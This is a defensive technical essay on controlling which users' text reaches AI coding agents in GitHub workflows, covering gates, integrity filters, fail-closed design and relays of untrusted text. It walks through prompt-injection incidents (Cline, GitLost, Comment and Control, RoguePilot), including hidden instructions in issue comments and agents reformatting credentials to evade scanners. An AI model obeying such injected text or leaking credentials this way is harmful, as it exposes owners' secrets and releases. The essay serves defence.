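RyotaK's bot broke the first condition because the harness used the ending of the account's name to decide whether to allow it. In OpenClaw, the harness checked the account but used an approval meant for a different place. The edited issue broke the second condition. In the flaw CodeAnt found, the harness tested the two conditions on different events, so both tests could pass even when the rule wasn't satisfied.

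Sood's *Claude Code Action Bug* compares this flaw with two others that CodeAnt found in developers' tools. In all three, a check was correct when it ran, but the software later read something that had changed. Testing each check separately would miss such a flaw. A better test is to have a low-ranking user change everything their role allows after a higher-ranking user has started a run, and see whether the model's input changes.

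Developers also have to apply the rule at every entry point. The human check protected tag mode months before it protected agent mode, and the time cutoff covered comments before it covered titles. Files are another entry point. If a workflow checks out a stranger's pull request before Claude starts, Claude runs in a folder whose contents the stranger chose, possibly including Claude's settings. The *Security* document recommends checking out the project's own version first and putting the stranger's files in a separate subfolder.

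The rule is harder to follow once the agent is running. In one of Anthropic's triage workflows, the prompt contained only the issue's number, and Claude fetched the text with a tool. A snapshot in the prompt doesn't cover text that the agent fetches later, so the tool would need to apply the same cutoff. During a long task, though, the maintainer may want the agent to notice a correction posted halfway through. The harness could treat the correction as a new event and check its author before adding it to the model's input.

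Endorsements have the same weakness. A maintainer who labels a stranger's issue "human-reviewed" has reviewed only one version of it. If the stranger can edit the issue afterwards and keep the label, the new text counts as reviewed even though no maintainer has read it. The filter could prevent this by recording when the maintainer applied the label and ignoring the endorsement if the text has changed since.

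### Stolen accounts

An attacker using a stolen account can pass the checks on author, event and text. GitHub checks that a password or token is valid, but the credential doesn't show who is using it. If an attacker logs in as the maintainer and asks the agent to change the release process, the account has permission, the event is genuine, and the text hasn't changed since the request.

Attackers may not need to take over an account to put words under a trusted user's name. In RyotaK's combined attack, a temporary token that could edit issues was enough. The time cutoff now blocks such an edit only if it comes after the maintainer triggers the agent. A filter that checks only the original author would also let an earlier edit through, so the harness would have to check who last edited the text as well as who first wrote it. Even that wouldn't help if the attacker had the maintainer's own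 credentials. Short-lived credentials would give the attacker less time, but until they expired the gate still couldn't distinguish the attacker from the owner.

The most useful protection is probably to require a second person to approve the most damaging actions. BoostSecurity Labs recommends GitHub's environment secrets as a defence against insiders who have write access, and someone using a stolen account has the same access as an insider. An owner can set GitHub to withhold these secrets from a job until a reviewer approves it. If the release key is one of them, an attacker with the maintainer's account can start the agent and perhaps change some code, but can't publish a release without deceiving another person or taking over a second account. A project with a single maintainer can't use this protection.

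### The attack on Cline

Researchers found the flaws in Claude Code Action by studying and testing it, but an attack on a real project, Cline, needed none of them. Cline makes an AI coding assistant, and it used Claude Code Action to sort new issues. Drawing on an account by Adnan Khan, Willison (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that the workflow ran whenever anyone opened an issue, and that its prompt included the issue's title. Claude could also run commands and write files.

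In February 2026, attackers used an issue title to take control of that run. They stole a token for publishing on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, and released an unauthorised version of Cline's software, according to The Hacker News (2026). RyotaK dates the attack to 17 February. Cline had let anyone start the agent, so the attackers didn't have to fake their identity to get past a gate.

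Anthropic's own example triage workflow also let any user start Claude, and RyotaK says many projects inherited the setting from it. He reported the problem to Anthropic on 17 January, a month before the attack on Cline. Anthropic then stopped publishing a summary of each run by default, because an attacker could use the summary to extract secrets. Over several further rounds of fixes, it also restricted some of the commands that could send data elsewhere.

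RyotaK thinks owners should avoid opening the gate, even for the label-only agents that Anthropic considers acceptable. He points out that permission to label issues on GitHub also lets the agent edit and delete them. The run also needs an Anthropic API key, which is worth stealing. He has reported around 50 ways to get past Claude Code's restrictions on running commands, so he doubts that those restrictions can contain an agent that reads hostile text. That is a good reason for caution, but many public repositories would have little use for a triage agent that nobody outside the project can start. A safer design would give the model no tools and have ordinary code apply a label from a fixed list.

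The attack on Cline suggests that, for now, gates left open are a bigger risk to owners than subtle race conditions. That could change as more owners close their gates, because attackers would then have more reason to look for flaws like the ones RyotaK and CodeAnt found. Attackers are already trying to exploit open gates elsewhere. Microsoft began its research into Claude Code Action after seeing prompt injection attempts in public repositories.

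## What should happen to a blocked message?

Cline's triage workflow accepted messages from anyone, so it never had to refuse one. A stricter gate regularly refuses messages, most of them from honest people. Its developers must decide what happens to refused messages and what the gate should do when it can't determine whether to refuse one.

### When the check has no clear answer

A gate needs an account, a tier, a threshold and usually a list, and any of these can be missing. Failing closed means something slightly different in each case:

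| Case | What failing closed requires | The mistake that lets the message in |
|---|---|---|
| The author is below the threshold | Refuse, whatever the message contains | Making an exception for urgent messages |
| The event has no verified author | Refuse, and write a separate rule for scheduled runs | Skipping the check because there is no account to look up |
| The permission lookup fails | Retry a few times, then refuse | Treating an error as a yes, or reusing an old answer |
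| The allowlist is empty or missing | Let nobody in through the list | Reading "no list" as "no restriction" |
| The block list is missing | Refuse everyone until somebody restores it | Reading it as an empty list |
| Two rules conflict | Apply the stricter one | Applying whichever comes last in the file |

A missing allowlist can be treated as empty, because that only keeps people out. A missing block list should not be, because that would let in accounts that somebody deliberately excluded. If a block list is meant to be empty, its owner should have to say so explicitly.

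GitHub's filter applies the stricter rule when labels or user lists conflict, but combining lists from different places can loosen it. An organisation can share lists of blocked users, trusted users, approval labels and refusal labels, and GitHub adds their entries to each workflow owner's own lists. Extra blocked users and refusal labels can only make the filter stricter, but extra trusted users let more text through, so the owner of a sensitive workflow would have to block a centrally trusted account to keep its text out.

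In this pseudocode, every unresolved case ends in refusal:

```
decide(event):
    try:
        policy  = load_policy()              # error if missing or malformed
        events  = policy.require("events")
        blocked = policy.require("blocked")  # may be empty, not absent
        minimum = policy.require("minimum")
        allowed = policy.get("allowed", nobody)
        author  = event.verified_account

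        if event.kind not in events:   return REFUSE("event")
        if author is missing:          return REFUSE("no author")
        if author in blocked:          return REFUSE("blocked")
        if author in allowed:          return START

        rank = look_up_permission(author)    # error if no clear answer
        if rank >= minimum:            return START
        return REFUSE("below minimum")
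    on any error:
        return REFUSE("check failed")
```

The harness starts the agent only if it receives START, so the agent also stays off if the gate crashes without answering. The lookup has to raise an error when the service returns nothing, because some programming languages would otherwise compare the empty answer with the minimum and continue. In JavaScript, for example, `null >= 0` is true.

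The lookup comes last so that an outage doesn't affect people on the allowlist. Everyone else has to wait until the service recovers. An attacker who can overload the service can therefore block their requests, but that is usually better than letting the attacker start the agent.

### Settings that nobody has changed

Many owners never change the access settings, so the defaults matter a lot. Claude Code Action has a safe default, since an owner has to add an asterisk to `allowed_non_write_users` to open it to everyone. sisaku-security's *AI Action Unrestricted Trigger Rule* describes an automatic check for that asterisk in workflow files.

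OpenClaw similarly requires an explicit wildcard to open its agent's direct messages to everyone. For groups, its *Security* overview gives an allowlist as the default, usually combined with a requirement to mention the agent. If the owner configures nothing, that list should be empty, which presumably keeps everyone out. But a few workspace channels, such as ClickClack, trust all workspace members by default. Each channel's page gives its exact defaults, so owners should check it before connecting a new channel. OpenClaw also has an audit command that warns owners when their settings drift from the safe defaults.

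If the owner of a public repository sets no minimum, GitHub's filter applies a strict one, "approved", when the workflow runs. Private and internal repositories have no default minimum, so the agent can read what any user wrote there. Setting "approved" in a private repository would remove very little, because GitHub gives everything in it that level anyway. But it would matter if somebody stole a colleague's account. The block list works only when a minimum is set, so without one the agent would presumably keep reading the thief's comments after the security team had blocked the account.

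Public repositories also have a gap. The proxy for setup commands ignores the user and label lists, and GitHub's compiler adds the proxy only when the owner has set a minimum integrity level. Under the automatic default, setup commands presumably run with no filter, so it's worth writing `min-integrity: approved` into the workflow file even though it looks redundant.

### Dropping, logging and holding

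The simplest way to handle a blocked message is to drop it silently, which gives an attacker no hint about which check stopped it. But an honest stranger doesn't know whether to wait or try again, and a maintainer whose gate keeps blocking a colleague by mistake may not find out for weeks.

Logging each removal helps the maintainer. Whenever GitHub's filter removes an item, it records the tool call, the author, the author's association with the project, the item's integrity tags and a reason. The owner can download just the runs in which this happened. GitHub's list of recorded fields doesn't include the item's text, which is sensible because a maintainer may well ask an agent to read the logs and explain a failed job, and the agent would then read any blocked text in them.

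The log is useful only if someone reads it. A burst of failed lookups points to an outage, while if the gate refuses the same contractor every morning, the maintainer probably forgot to add them to a list. Like GitHub's trial mode for actor rules, a log of refusals reveals only the people the gate wrongly keeps out.

**Holding a message** until a person approves it keeps useful messages without letting bad ones straight in. Since 28 July 2026, GitHub has held potentially malicious workflow runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) describes a real attack that tested this measure, though it didn't involve AI agents. The attackers used stolen tokens to add workflows that print a repository's secrets. The hold stopped these workflows in public repositories, but it doesn't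 cover private ones, where they ran without approval. GitHub's hold and its filter both assume that an account with access to a private repository belongs to somebody trustworthy, so a stolen token defeats both.

Holding messages for review also uses up people's attention. Claude Code asks developers for permission before it runs commands, and Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that they may stop checking carefully after too many interruptions. Developers can also choose not to be asked about a command again. Claude Code then saves the command to a file, including any password in it, and the security firm Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in copies of these files on public GitHub pages. A maintainer with forty held messages would probably start approving them unread too. The queue should therefore be short, and a message that nobody reviews in time should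 be refused automatically.

OpenClaw's pairing demands less of the owner's attention because the owner approves or rejects each sender once, instead of reviewing every message. The agent never processes the original message, so an approved sender presumably has to send it again.

### Telling the agent that something is missing

GitHub's filter gives the agent no sign that it has removed anything. In the earlier example with six open issues, an agent whose minimum is set to "approved" receives a list of three. If the maintainer asks how many issues are open, the agent will answer three. If the maintainer asks whether anyone else has hit a certain bug, the agent may say nobody has, even though several strangers have confirmed the bug.

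Gaps in a conversation can do more harm, because they can change what a later reply seems to refer to. Suppose the filter accepts comments from the maintainer and the contractor but blocks a stranger's. The contractor suggests deleting an old test, the stranger suggests repairing it instead, and the maintainer replies to the stranger, "Yes, do that." With the stranger's comment removed, the reply seems to refer to the contractor's suggestion, so the agent deletes the test. The agent makes this mistake without any attack, while following an instruction from a person it is supposed to obey.

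The harness could prevent this by replacing the comment with a notice, such as "One comment withheld: author below the minimum." The notice has to use fixed wording, because quoting the comment would put the stranger's text back in the context window, where it could influence the model as if it had never been blocked. A summary by another model isn't safe either, since it may repeat an instruction from the text. The notice should also leave out the issue's title, any link in the comment, and a chat user's display name, because the author chose them.

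When the agent sees a notice that a comment was blocked, it should tell the maintainer that it worked from an incomplete discussion, and ask about any instruction that seems to depend on the missing part. It shouldn't look for the comment elsewhere. In a public repository the same text is on an ordinary web page, which the agent could open with a general web tool that GitHub's filter doesn't cover. It also shouldn't stop work at every notice, because then a stranger could halt it with a single comment.

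Notices are less suitable when the harness withholds material because it is secret. If the agent's answer goes to a public page, even "one file withheld" may reveal that the file exists.

For an agent that follows discussions or answers questions about them, a short notice seems better than giving no notice, as GitHub does. Strangers would have a little influence because they could make notices appear, but they couldn't choose the wording. An agent that only tidies up merged code loses little by not knowing what strangers have said.

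### What Cline's open gate was for

Under the "approved" default, an agent in a public repository reads nothing by a stranger, or even by most past contributors, until a maintainer endorses it. GitHub Next's *Agentic Workflows* includes an example of a daily triage workflow set to this level. It sorts new issues from trusted contributors, whose reports probably need sorting least. The maintainer still has to go through all the others by hand, which is the work most people would want a triage agent to do, and so may be tempted to loosen the setting.

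Cline did that on 21 December 2025. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident, confirms that the company set `allowed_non_write_users` to the asterisk. Cline turned off the default gate to give everyone's issues a quick first response.

Cline also limited the agent in other ways. Its GitHub token let it read the code and edit issues but not change the code. According to Adnan Khan, the researcher who found the flaw, the only secret the agent could reach directly was the Anthropic API key. But the triage workflow shared a cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps between runs to save time, with the workflow that published nightly test versions. Anyone who took control of the triage run could leave files in the cache, and the nightly workflow would later run them with access to its publishing credentials. Those credentials could also publish production releases, so Cline's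 rule that a maintainer must approve such releases offered less protection than it seemed to.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and got no reply until he published it on 9 February. Cline then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and replaced its credentials, but deleted the wrong npm token. On 17 February, somebody used the token that still worked to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. It was available for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program that users hadn't asked for. Rizwan says it contained no malicious code.

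The thief may have got in through an issue, but this isn't certain, although The Hacker News and sisaku-security both present it as fact. Khan found signs of cache tampering between 31 January and 3 February and calls the triage workflow the most obvious route, but says the starting point is unclear. The open gate was a serious flaw either way, because Khan had already used it to run commands in a copy of the repository.

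Cline has since removed its AI triage workflows, so strangers' reports now wait for a person to read them, as they did before December. Rizwan says any future AI triage workflows will be read-only and have no shell access, and that workflows with publishing credentials no longer use the cache.

### GitLost

On 6 July 2026, Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, published *GitLost* (Levi, 2026), which demonstrates an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows. When somebody assigned an issue, the agent in the demonstration read its title and body and replied in a public comment. The agent could also read other repositories, including private ones. Levi's team wrote an issue that looked like a colleague's routine request and included a question about a file in a private repository. The agent posted the file's contents in public. GitHub's guardrails should have prevented this, but Levi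 got past them with a small change of wording.

The access settings are harder to establish here than for Cline. MCP Directory's *GitLost* (2026) reproduces the workflow's configuration, in which the researchers set neither a minimum integrity level nor any role restrictions, so GitHub's defaults applied. The workflow was triggered by the issue's assignment, so a gate that checked who caused the event would have checked whoever assigned the issue rather than its author. Levi says that an automation assigned it and MCP Directory says that the researchers did, but in either case the issue's author didn't have to pass the gate.

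The context filter should have been a second barrier. The compiled workflow took the filter's minimum level from a variable that GitHub fills in when the run starts, and GitHub's documented default for a public repository is "approved". At that level, the filter should remove a stranger's issue whenever the agent fetches it with a GitHub tool. The text could still have reached the model in at least two ways. Noma used its own repository, so the issue may have come from an account that GitHub trusted there. Or the workflow may have put the text straight into the prompt, where the filter would have missed it because it checks only the results of tool calls. GitHub Next documents a variable that inserts the triggering issue this way. The demonstration is therefore weak evidence about how the filter handles strangers, but it suggests that owners shouldn't rely on the filter to check the message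 that started the run.

Several developers objected that the researchers had caused the leak themselves. The workflow's declared permissions covered only its own repository, and the agent could read the private one because the researchers had supplied a separate token with broader access. GitHub's documentation advises against this. MCP Directory accepts the point but replies that a demonstration has to create the conditions it tests, and that some real organisations probably use one broad token for convenience. Both sides seem right, since the token was the owner's mistake and GitHub's layers did nothing to contain it. The policy on the agent's output accepted data from any source, so nothing compared the private file's secrecy label with the public page it was going to.

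GitHub hadn't changed the code when The Next Web covered the demonstration in *‘GitLost’*. Noma had proposed only a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. Kiteworks reported in *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* that GitHub later updated its documentation.

### A weak agent for strangers

Owners who want help with strangers' reports can send those reports to an agent with very limited powers and keep them from the agent that edits code. GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) describes a plausible candidate, which runs on every new or reopened issue and adds one of seven labels, such as "bug" or "question". An attacker who fully controlled its choice could pick only one of eight outcomes, counting no label, and the resulting three bits of information are far too little to contain an instruction.

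But the same agent also posts a comment that explains the label and outlines how to address the issue. A comment can contain an instruction for another agent, or a secret that the first agent has read. Since an agent like this is meant to read untrusted text, under the Rule of Two it could have access to private data or a way to publish, but not both. Noma's agent had both, even though it could only read and comment.

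Cline's agent must also have looked fairly weak to its owners, since it couldn't change any code. To judge how weak such an agent really is, an owner has to include everything it can leave behind for a more powerful program to use. Four things shouldn't pass from the weak agent to a stronger one:

- **Text.** This includes summaries and comments, which GitHub's filter may treat as approved because a recognised bot posted them.
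- **Files**, whether in a cache, a branch or the output of a build.
- **Credentials.** A key for test versions has to be unable to publish real ones.
- **Authority.** The weak agent must not be able to add an approval label, or any label that starts the stronger agent.

It can safely pass on a label from the fixed list once ordinary code has checked the label. The harness can add the issue's number, which it should take from the original event and not from the model's output. The stronger agent then has to fetch the issue through its own filter, set to its own minimum, and won't receive the stranger's text unless a maintainer has endorsed it.

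An owner can only enforce these limits on exchanges they know about. GitHub designed its agentic workflows as separate stages with explicit exchanges of data between them, so an owner can check them. Cline's cache was dangerous because it connected workflows implicitly. Khan points out that any workflow can write to a repository's cache, even if its file never mentions caching, so reading the triage workflow wouldn't have revealed the connection. A live test is more likely to find it. *GitInject* (2026) presents an open-source framework for such tests, which creates temporary repositories and triggers real workflow runs in them. Earlier benchmarks only simulated an agent's tool calls.

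With all these limits in place, letting strangers reach the weak agent is reasonably safe but doesn't achieve much. The labels help the maintainer decide which reports to read first, though the maintainer still has to read each one before letting the stronger agent work on it.

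## When a trusted person passes on untrusted text

Once the maintainer has read the stranger's issue and decided that the bug is real, they would naturally give the issue to the agent that edits code. They might assign it to the agent, paste it into a request or add an approval label. Each of these is a relay, in which a trusted person, program or agent passes on text that an untrusted party wrote. If the gate and the filter are strict, a stranger's bug report can reach the agent only through a relay, so maintainers who want the agent's help with such reports will relay them often.

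A gate checks who sent a message, but the danger depends on who wrote each part of it. Suppose an account $s$ sends a message made up of passages $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and let $w(p_i)$ be the author of passage $p_i$. With $t$ for an author's tier and $\theta$ for the threshold, the gate tests

$$t(s) \ge \theta$$

but the message is free of low-trust text only if

$$t\big(w(p_i)\big) \ge \theta \quad \text{for every } i$$

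Both tests give the same answer if the maintainer typed the whole message, but if the maintainer pasted in the stranger's report, the message passes the gate's test and fails the other. Fixing the flaws found in Claude Code Action wouldn't help, because the gate correctly identified the account and the event, and nobody changed the text afterwards.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described a similar problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which recent work on agents, including *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), still cites. In his example, a compiler had permission to write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. The folder also contained the company's billing records. A user without access to the folder told the compiler to save some output under the name of the billing file. The compiler used the permission the company had given it to carry out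 the user's request, and overwrote the records.

An agent with a release key is in much the same position as the compiler. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe prompt injection as untrusted content being acted on with the authority of the person who set the task. They recommend keeping one record of who holds authority and who passed it to whom, and another of where each piece of content came from. The harness should check both whenever the agent tries to use a tool. A trigger gate checks only the record of authority.

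Relayed requests are harder to catch than Hardy's case. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack as one in which the agent accesses something that the authenticated user has no permission to access. For example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries, and the agent can open the personnel database although the employee can't. Checking the employee's permissions would stop this. But if the maintainer passes on a stranger's request to change the release process, the same check lets it through, because the authenticated user is the maintainer, who does have permission. The test for choosing a gate's threshold also misses relayed requests, because it depends only on whether the agent can do more than the person who starts it.

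*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses a wider definition that covers relays, in which the agent is authorised to act but the person never intended this use of its authority. One of the paper's requirements is that each step's authority be traceable to a human's grant. This helps against other attacks, but a relay would meet the requirement because its authority does trace back to the maintainer.

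It can be hard to tell what the maintainer meant. *Silent Egress* (2026) says that the ambiguity with agents is about what the user intended, whereas in the traditional confused deputy problem it is about whom the deputy serves. Someone who passes on a bug report may mean "fix this bug" or "do what this says", and the second is sometimes reasonable. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) says that a user who tells an agent to follow a recipe authorises the actions in it, within the scope of what the user delegated. By that rule, a maintainer who asks the agent to follow the stranger's steps for reproducing a crash has authorised those steps, but nothing to do with releases. An author check can't determine that scope, because it depends on how the maintainer worded the request.

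### How text gets passed on

The simplest way for a trusted user to pass on untrusted text on GitHub is to assign a stranger's issue to an agent. The issue then becomes the agent's task, so a filter that removed it would leave the agent with nothing to do. Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Comment and Control*, call this kind of attack indirect triggering, because an authorised user has to start the agent after looking at the attacker's text.

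People can also relay an issue without meaning to. GitHub lets developers open a codespace, an online workspace with Copilot built in, directly from an issue. According to The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (2026), Copilot then automatically took the issue's description as its prompt, and an instruction hidden there could make it leak the codespace's access token. The developer only had to open the codespace. Orca Security reported the flaw, and Microsoft has since fixed it.

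Pasting and forwarding put a stranger's words in a trusted person's message. A chat service may mark a message as forwarded, which gives the harness a sign that the sender probably didn't write it, but pasted text has no such mark. People are also especially likely to paste text they haven't read closely, such as a long error log, because they often want the agent to read it for them.

Quoting a message in a reply doesn't always preserve who wrote it. In some chat services, a reply refers to the original message, so the harness can look up its author. OpenClaw's context visibility setting relies on this. Quoting a comment on GitHub copies its text into the new comment with a symbol in front of each line, which marks the text as a quotation but doesn't identify its author. Email is worse in practice, because a two-word reply often has a whole thread quoted underneath it.

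**Approving an item** without seeing all of it also relays any untrusted text hidden in it. Fendley and colleagues mention three kinds of text that a reviewer is unlikely to notice but the agent still reads: source comments that the formatted page doesn't display, collapsed sections, and zero-width characters. The problem extends beyond GitHub. In July 2026, Underhill reported in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's other service for managing code, could get an agent to use a developer's permissions to reach sensitive data.

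Merging is the strongest form of approval, and GitHub's filter ranks merged content highest, regardless of who wrote it. GitHub Next gives the sensible reason that a commit can't change after a maintainer merges it. But reviewers mostly check whether code works, and they may pay less attention to a paragraph of documentation that an agent could take as an instruction. Once that paragraph is merged, the agent may read it on every later run.

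That ranking also applies to merged pull requests, not only their commits. The author of a merged pull request can still edit its description, and GitHub Next doesn't mention an exception for later edits. If there is none, a stranger whose small fix was accepted a year ago could add new text that receives GitHub's highest rank.

Instruction files are the riskiest files to merge, because many coding agents look in the repository for a file that tells them how to work on the project and treat it as guidance from whoever runs the agent. *GitInject* tested eleven attacks across agents from four providers and found this to be the central structural failure. The workflows loaded the attacker's file from a pull request that nobody had accepted. Requiring a merge would have been a real improvement, but the defence would then depend on the reviewer noticing what the file tells an agent to do.

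GitHub's filter rates everything in a private repository as "approved", but colleagues often bring in outside text. If a help-desk program files each customer's email as an issue in a company's private repository, the filter would rate those emails the same as text written by staff.

Bots also pass on untrusted text in public. GitHub's built-in list of trusted bots includes Dependabot, so the release notes it copies count as "approved" too. The danger can extend beyond agents that read those notes. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,033 AI-assisted actions, describes a pattern in which an attacker's influence passes through an agent's output into a later script. The script runs what it receives without a model first checking whether the instruction makes sense.

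The same applies between agents. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) warns that agents may accept one another's messages without checking their authority. If a harness passes outside text to a second agent as if a user had written it, the harness gives that text a user's authority.

### Comment and Control

Aonan Guan, a security engineer, published the best-known demonstration of a relay on 15 April 2026. His post, which ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces, describes attacks on three products that run on GitHub. He found the first attack himself and worked on the others with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. He called the pattern "Comment and Control" because the attacker sends the instructions and collects the stolen credentials through GitHub.

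| Product | Where the attacker's text was | What started the agent | What leaked | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Opening the pull request | An Anthropic API key and a GitHub token | $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | An issue's title and comments | The issue or a comment | A Gemini API key | $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot's coding agent | Hidden part of an issue | A person assigning the issue to Copilot | Four credentials, including GitHub tokens | $500 |

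Only the Copilot attack needed a trusted person. In the other two, the workflow ran as soon as an outsider posted something, so the weakness was an open gate, as it was at Cline. (The attack on Anthropic's product also depended on an owner having given secrets to workflows started from a stranger's fork.)

The attack on Copilot succeeded even though its gate worked. Guan's issue looked like an ordinary request, but it contained instructions in a comment that GitHub's formatted page doesn't display. A person with write access would see a harmless issue and assign it to Copilot. The agent then collected credentials from the machine it was running on and put them in a pull request, where Guan could read them.

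GitHub had three further protections against this, but none stopped it. GitHub removed credentials from the environment of the commands Copilot ran, but other processes on the machine still had them. It scanned Copilot's changes for anything that looked like a credential, but the agent changed the credentials' format so that the scanner missed them. It also restricted Copilot's network access, but it had to let Copilot open pull requests.

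Anthropic rated the problem as critical, at 9.4 out of 10, but told Guan that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". The company blocked one command used in the attack and added a warning to the documentation. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. It reopened the report after Guan showed from Copilot's own code that GitHub had designed the agent to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub then called the problem a known architectural limitation and said it was looking for ways to restrict it.

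Google added warnings to the system prompt, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Guan told SecurityWeek that this left the agent's tools unchanged, and that the attack on Anthropic's product would still work in principle with different text. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the companies published a security advisory, so people running older versions may not have known about the risk. GitHub's March security roadmap already included narrower access to secrets and a firewall for outgoing traffic, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*.

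Those measures limit what a hijacked agent can reach or send. Filtering hidden text is meant to keep hidden instructions from reaching the agent when a trusted person passes them on. GitHub's guide to the risks of Copilot cloud agent, as it stood in June 2026, says that GitHub removes hidden characters before passing a user's input to the agent, and that text in a hidden comment doesn't reach it. If the filter works as described, Guan's issue would now reach the agent without its instructions. GitHub doesn't say when the filtering began, so it isn't clear whether GitHub added it in response to his report or his text got past an earlier version.

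A filter can remove hidden comments with very little loss. Projects often use them in issue templates to tell people what to write, and an agent doesn't need that guidance. But people use collapsed sections for long logs that the agent may need to fix the bug, so a filter can't treat all text that a reviewer might miss as hostile. Filtering hidden text also doesn't stop an instruction that is visible in the middle of a long report.

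It is hard to know how common relay attacks are. Fendley and colleagues tested 112,568 GitHub workflows and found 4,174 that an attacker could hijack. But their tool looked for ways an outsider could start the agent directly, so the count mostly covers workflows that fail to block outsiders from doing so. As owners fix those workflows, attackers will have more reason to write issues that a maintainer would want to assign to the agent.

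### One sentence and a pasted report

Suppose the maintainer comments "Please fix the crash described below" and pastes in the stranger's 300-word report, including the sentence about releases. The gate lets the comment through. What integrity level should the comment have?

The simplest answer is to give the message the sender's level:

$$I(m) = I(s)$$

The maintainer's comments are "approved", so all 306 words are too. A more cautious rule is to use the lowest level among the passages:

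$$I(m) = \min_i \, I(p_i)$$

The maintainer's sentence is "approved" and the stranger's report is "none", so the message is "none". A third possibility is to keep a separate label for each passage. If GitHub's filter could apply each rule with a minimum of "approved", the results would be:

| Rule | Label | What the agent receives | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's level | Approved | Everything | The request about releases looks like the maintainer's |
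| Lowest level | None | Nothing | The maintainer's own request disappears |
| One label per passage | Approved, then none | The maintainer's sentence | The agent doesn't know which crash to fix |

None of these works as a filter, because the agent has to read the stranger's words to do what the maintainer asked. The lowest level is much more useful for deciding what the agent may do after it has read the message. The harness could let the agent see everything but treat the run as influenced by a stranger. The agent could then reproduce the crash and draft a patch, but would have to ask before touching the release process. The drawback is that a single pasted line restricts the whole run.

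Separate labels reduce that drawback. The harness could present the first sentence as an instruction and the report as untrusted data, which has no authority by default under OpenAI's chain of command. FIDES or CaMeL could go further by planning from the trusted sentence alone, but "fix the crash described below" gives a planner little information.

However, the lowest-level rule and the separate labels both assume that the harness can identify which words are the stranger's, and in this example it can't. GitHub stores the stranger's name with the original issue, but copying the report copies only its text. When the maintainer pastes that text into a new comment and posts it, GitHub records the maintainer as the only author. The harness therefore treats the comment as a single passage by the maintainer, and the lowest level among the passages is "approved". The lowest-level rule ends up approving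 the stranger's text, as a less cautious rule would, with no sign that anything is wrong.

### Keeping track of who wrote what

Labels on outside text can survive as the text moves between programs. To test workflows, Fendley and colleagues built a system that marks each piece of outside text and records which characters it covers. If a program joins two strings, the system shifts the recorded ranges, and if a program cuts a string, the system shortens them. When text passes from one program to the next, the system wraps it in a temporary marker and removes the marker before the next program reads the text. The researchers used the system to find where an attacker's text ended up in the model's input, but a harness could use the same method to label outside text.

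That would handle an assigned issue, because GitHub supplies the author along with the text. It would also handle a quotation linked to its original. For merged files, a harness could use the project's history to label each line with the person who last changed it. However, a maintainer who reformats a file would be labelled as the author of everything in it. A bot would have to mark which parts of its message came from elsewhere.

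Pasted text is the main gap. A harness could compare each new comment with earlier ones and give any passage that matches a stranger's comment the stranger's label. This would catch the pasted report in the example, but not one that arrived by email or that the maintainer had translated or tidied up. A program with its own text box can do a little better, since it can detect pasting and mark the pasted text as of unknown origin, but it would then also distrust text the maintainer copied from their own notes.

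The maintainer could instead describe the bug in their own words. They wouldn't retype an instruction they can't see, and few people would include an odd request about releases. The maintainer could still repeat bad advice, such as the suggestion to turn off certificate checking, and some useful detail will be lost. But for a short report this is probably the best protection available, and it needs no new software.

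**Showing the approver exactly what the agent will read** deals with hidden text from the other side. The rule for avoiding text changed after authorisation doesn't help here, since a hidden instruction is in the issue from the start. Let $X$ be the text the model receives and $V$ the text that the person saw before approving it. The harness needs to ensure that

$$X \subseteq V$$

Removing hidden comments shrinks $X$. Showing the raw text, with collapsed sections open and invisible characters marked, enlarges $V$. It also covers hiding places that the filter's developers haven't thought of. But people don't necessarily read what is displayed, and a maintainer faced with a 5,000-line log will probably scroll to the end. Showing the raw text also doesn't help when a bot's message reaches the agent without anyone approving it.

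The harness can store a fingerprint of the approved text, compare it before each run, and cancel the approval if the text has changed. Even a spelling correction would cancel the approval, so maintainers would sometimes have to approve an issue twice. If the issue links to another page, the fingerprint covers the address but not the page's content. Fendley and colleagues include changes to linked material in their description of the attack.

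The next table sets these three remedies against the kinds of relay:

| Relay | A label for each passage | Showing the exact text | Cancelling approval after edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning a stranger's issue | Works | Works if the person reads it | Works, except for linked pages |
| Pasting text | Fails unless the text matches a known original | Helps if the person checks before sending | Irrelevant, since the copy doesn't change |
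| Forwarding, or quoting in a reply | Works if the service links to the original | Helps if it shows the whole thread | Needed only if the harness fetches the original |
| Approving an item | Works | Works if the person reads it | Works, except for linked pages |
| Merging a file | Works until someone rewrites the lines | Helps if reviewers look for instructions | Needed for the description, not for the commit |
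| A trusted bot repeating text | Works only if the bot marks what it copied | Fails if nobody approves the message | Fails if nobody approves the message |

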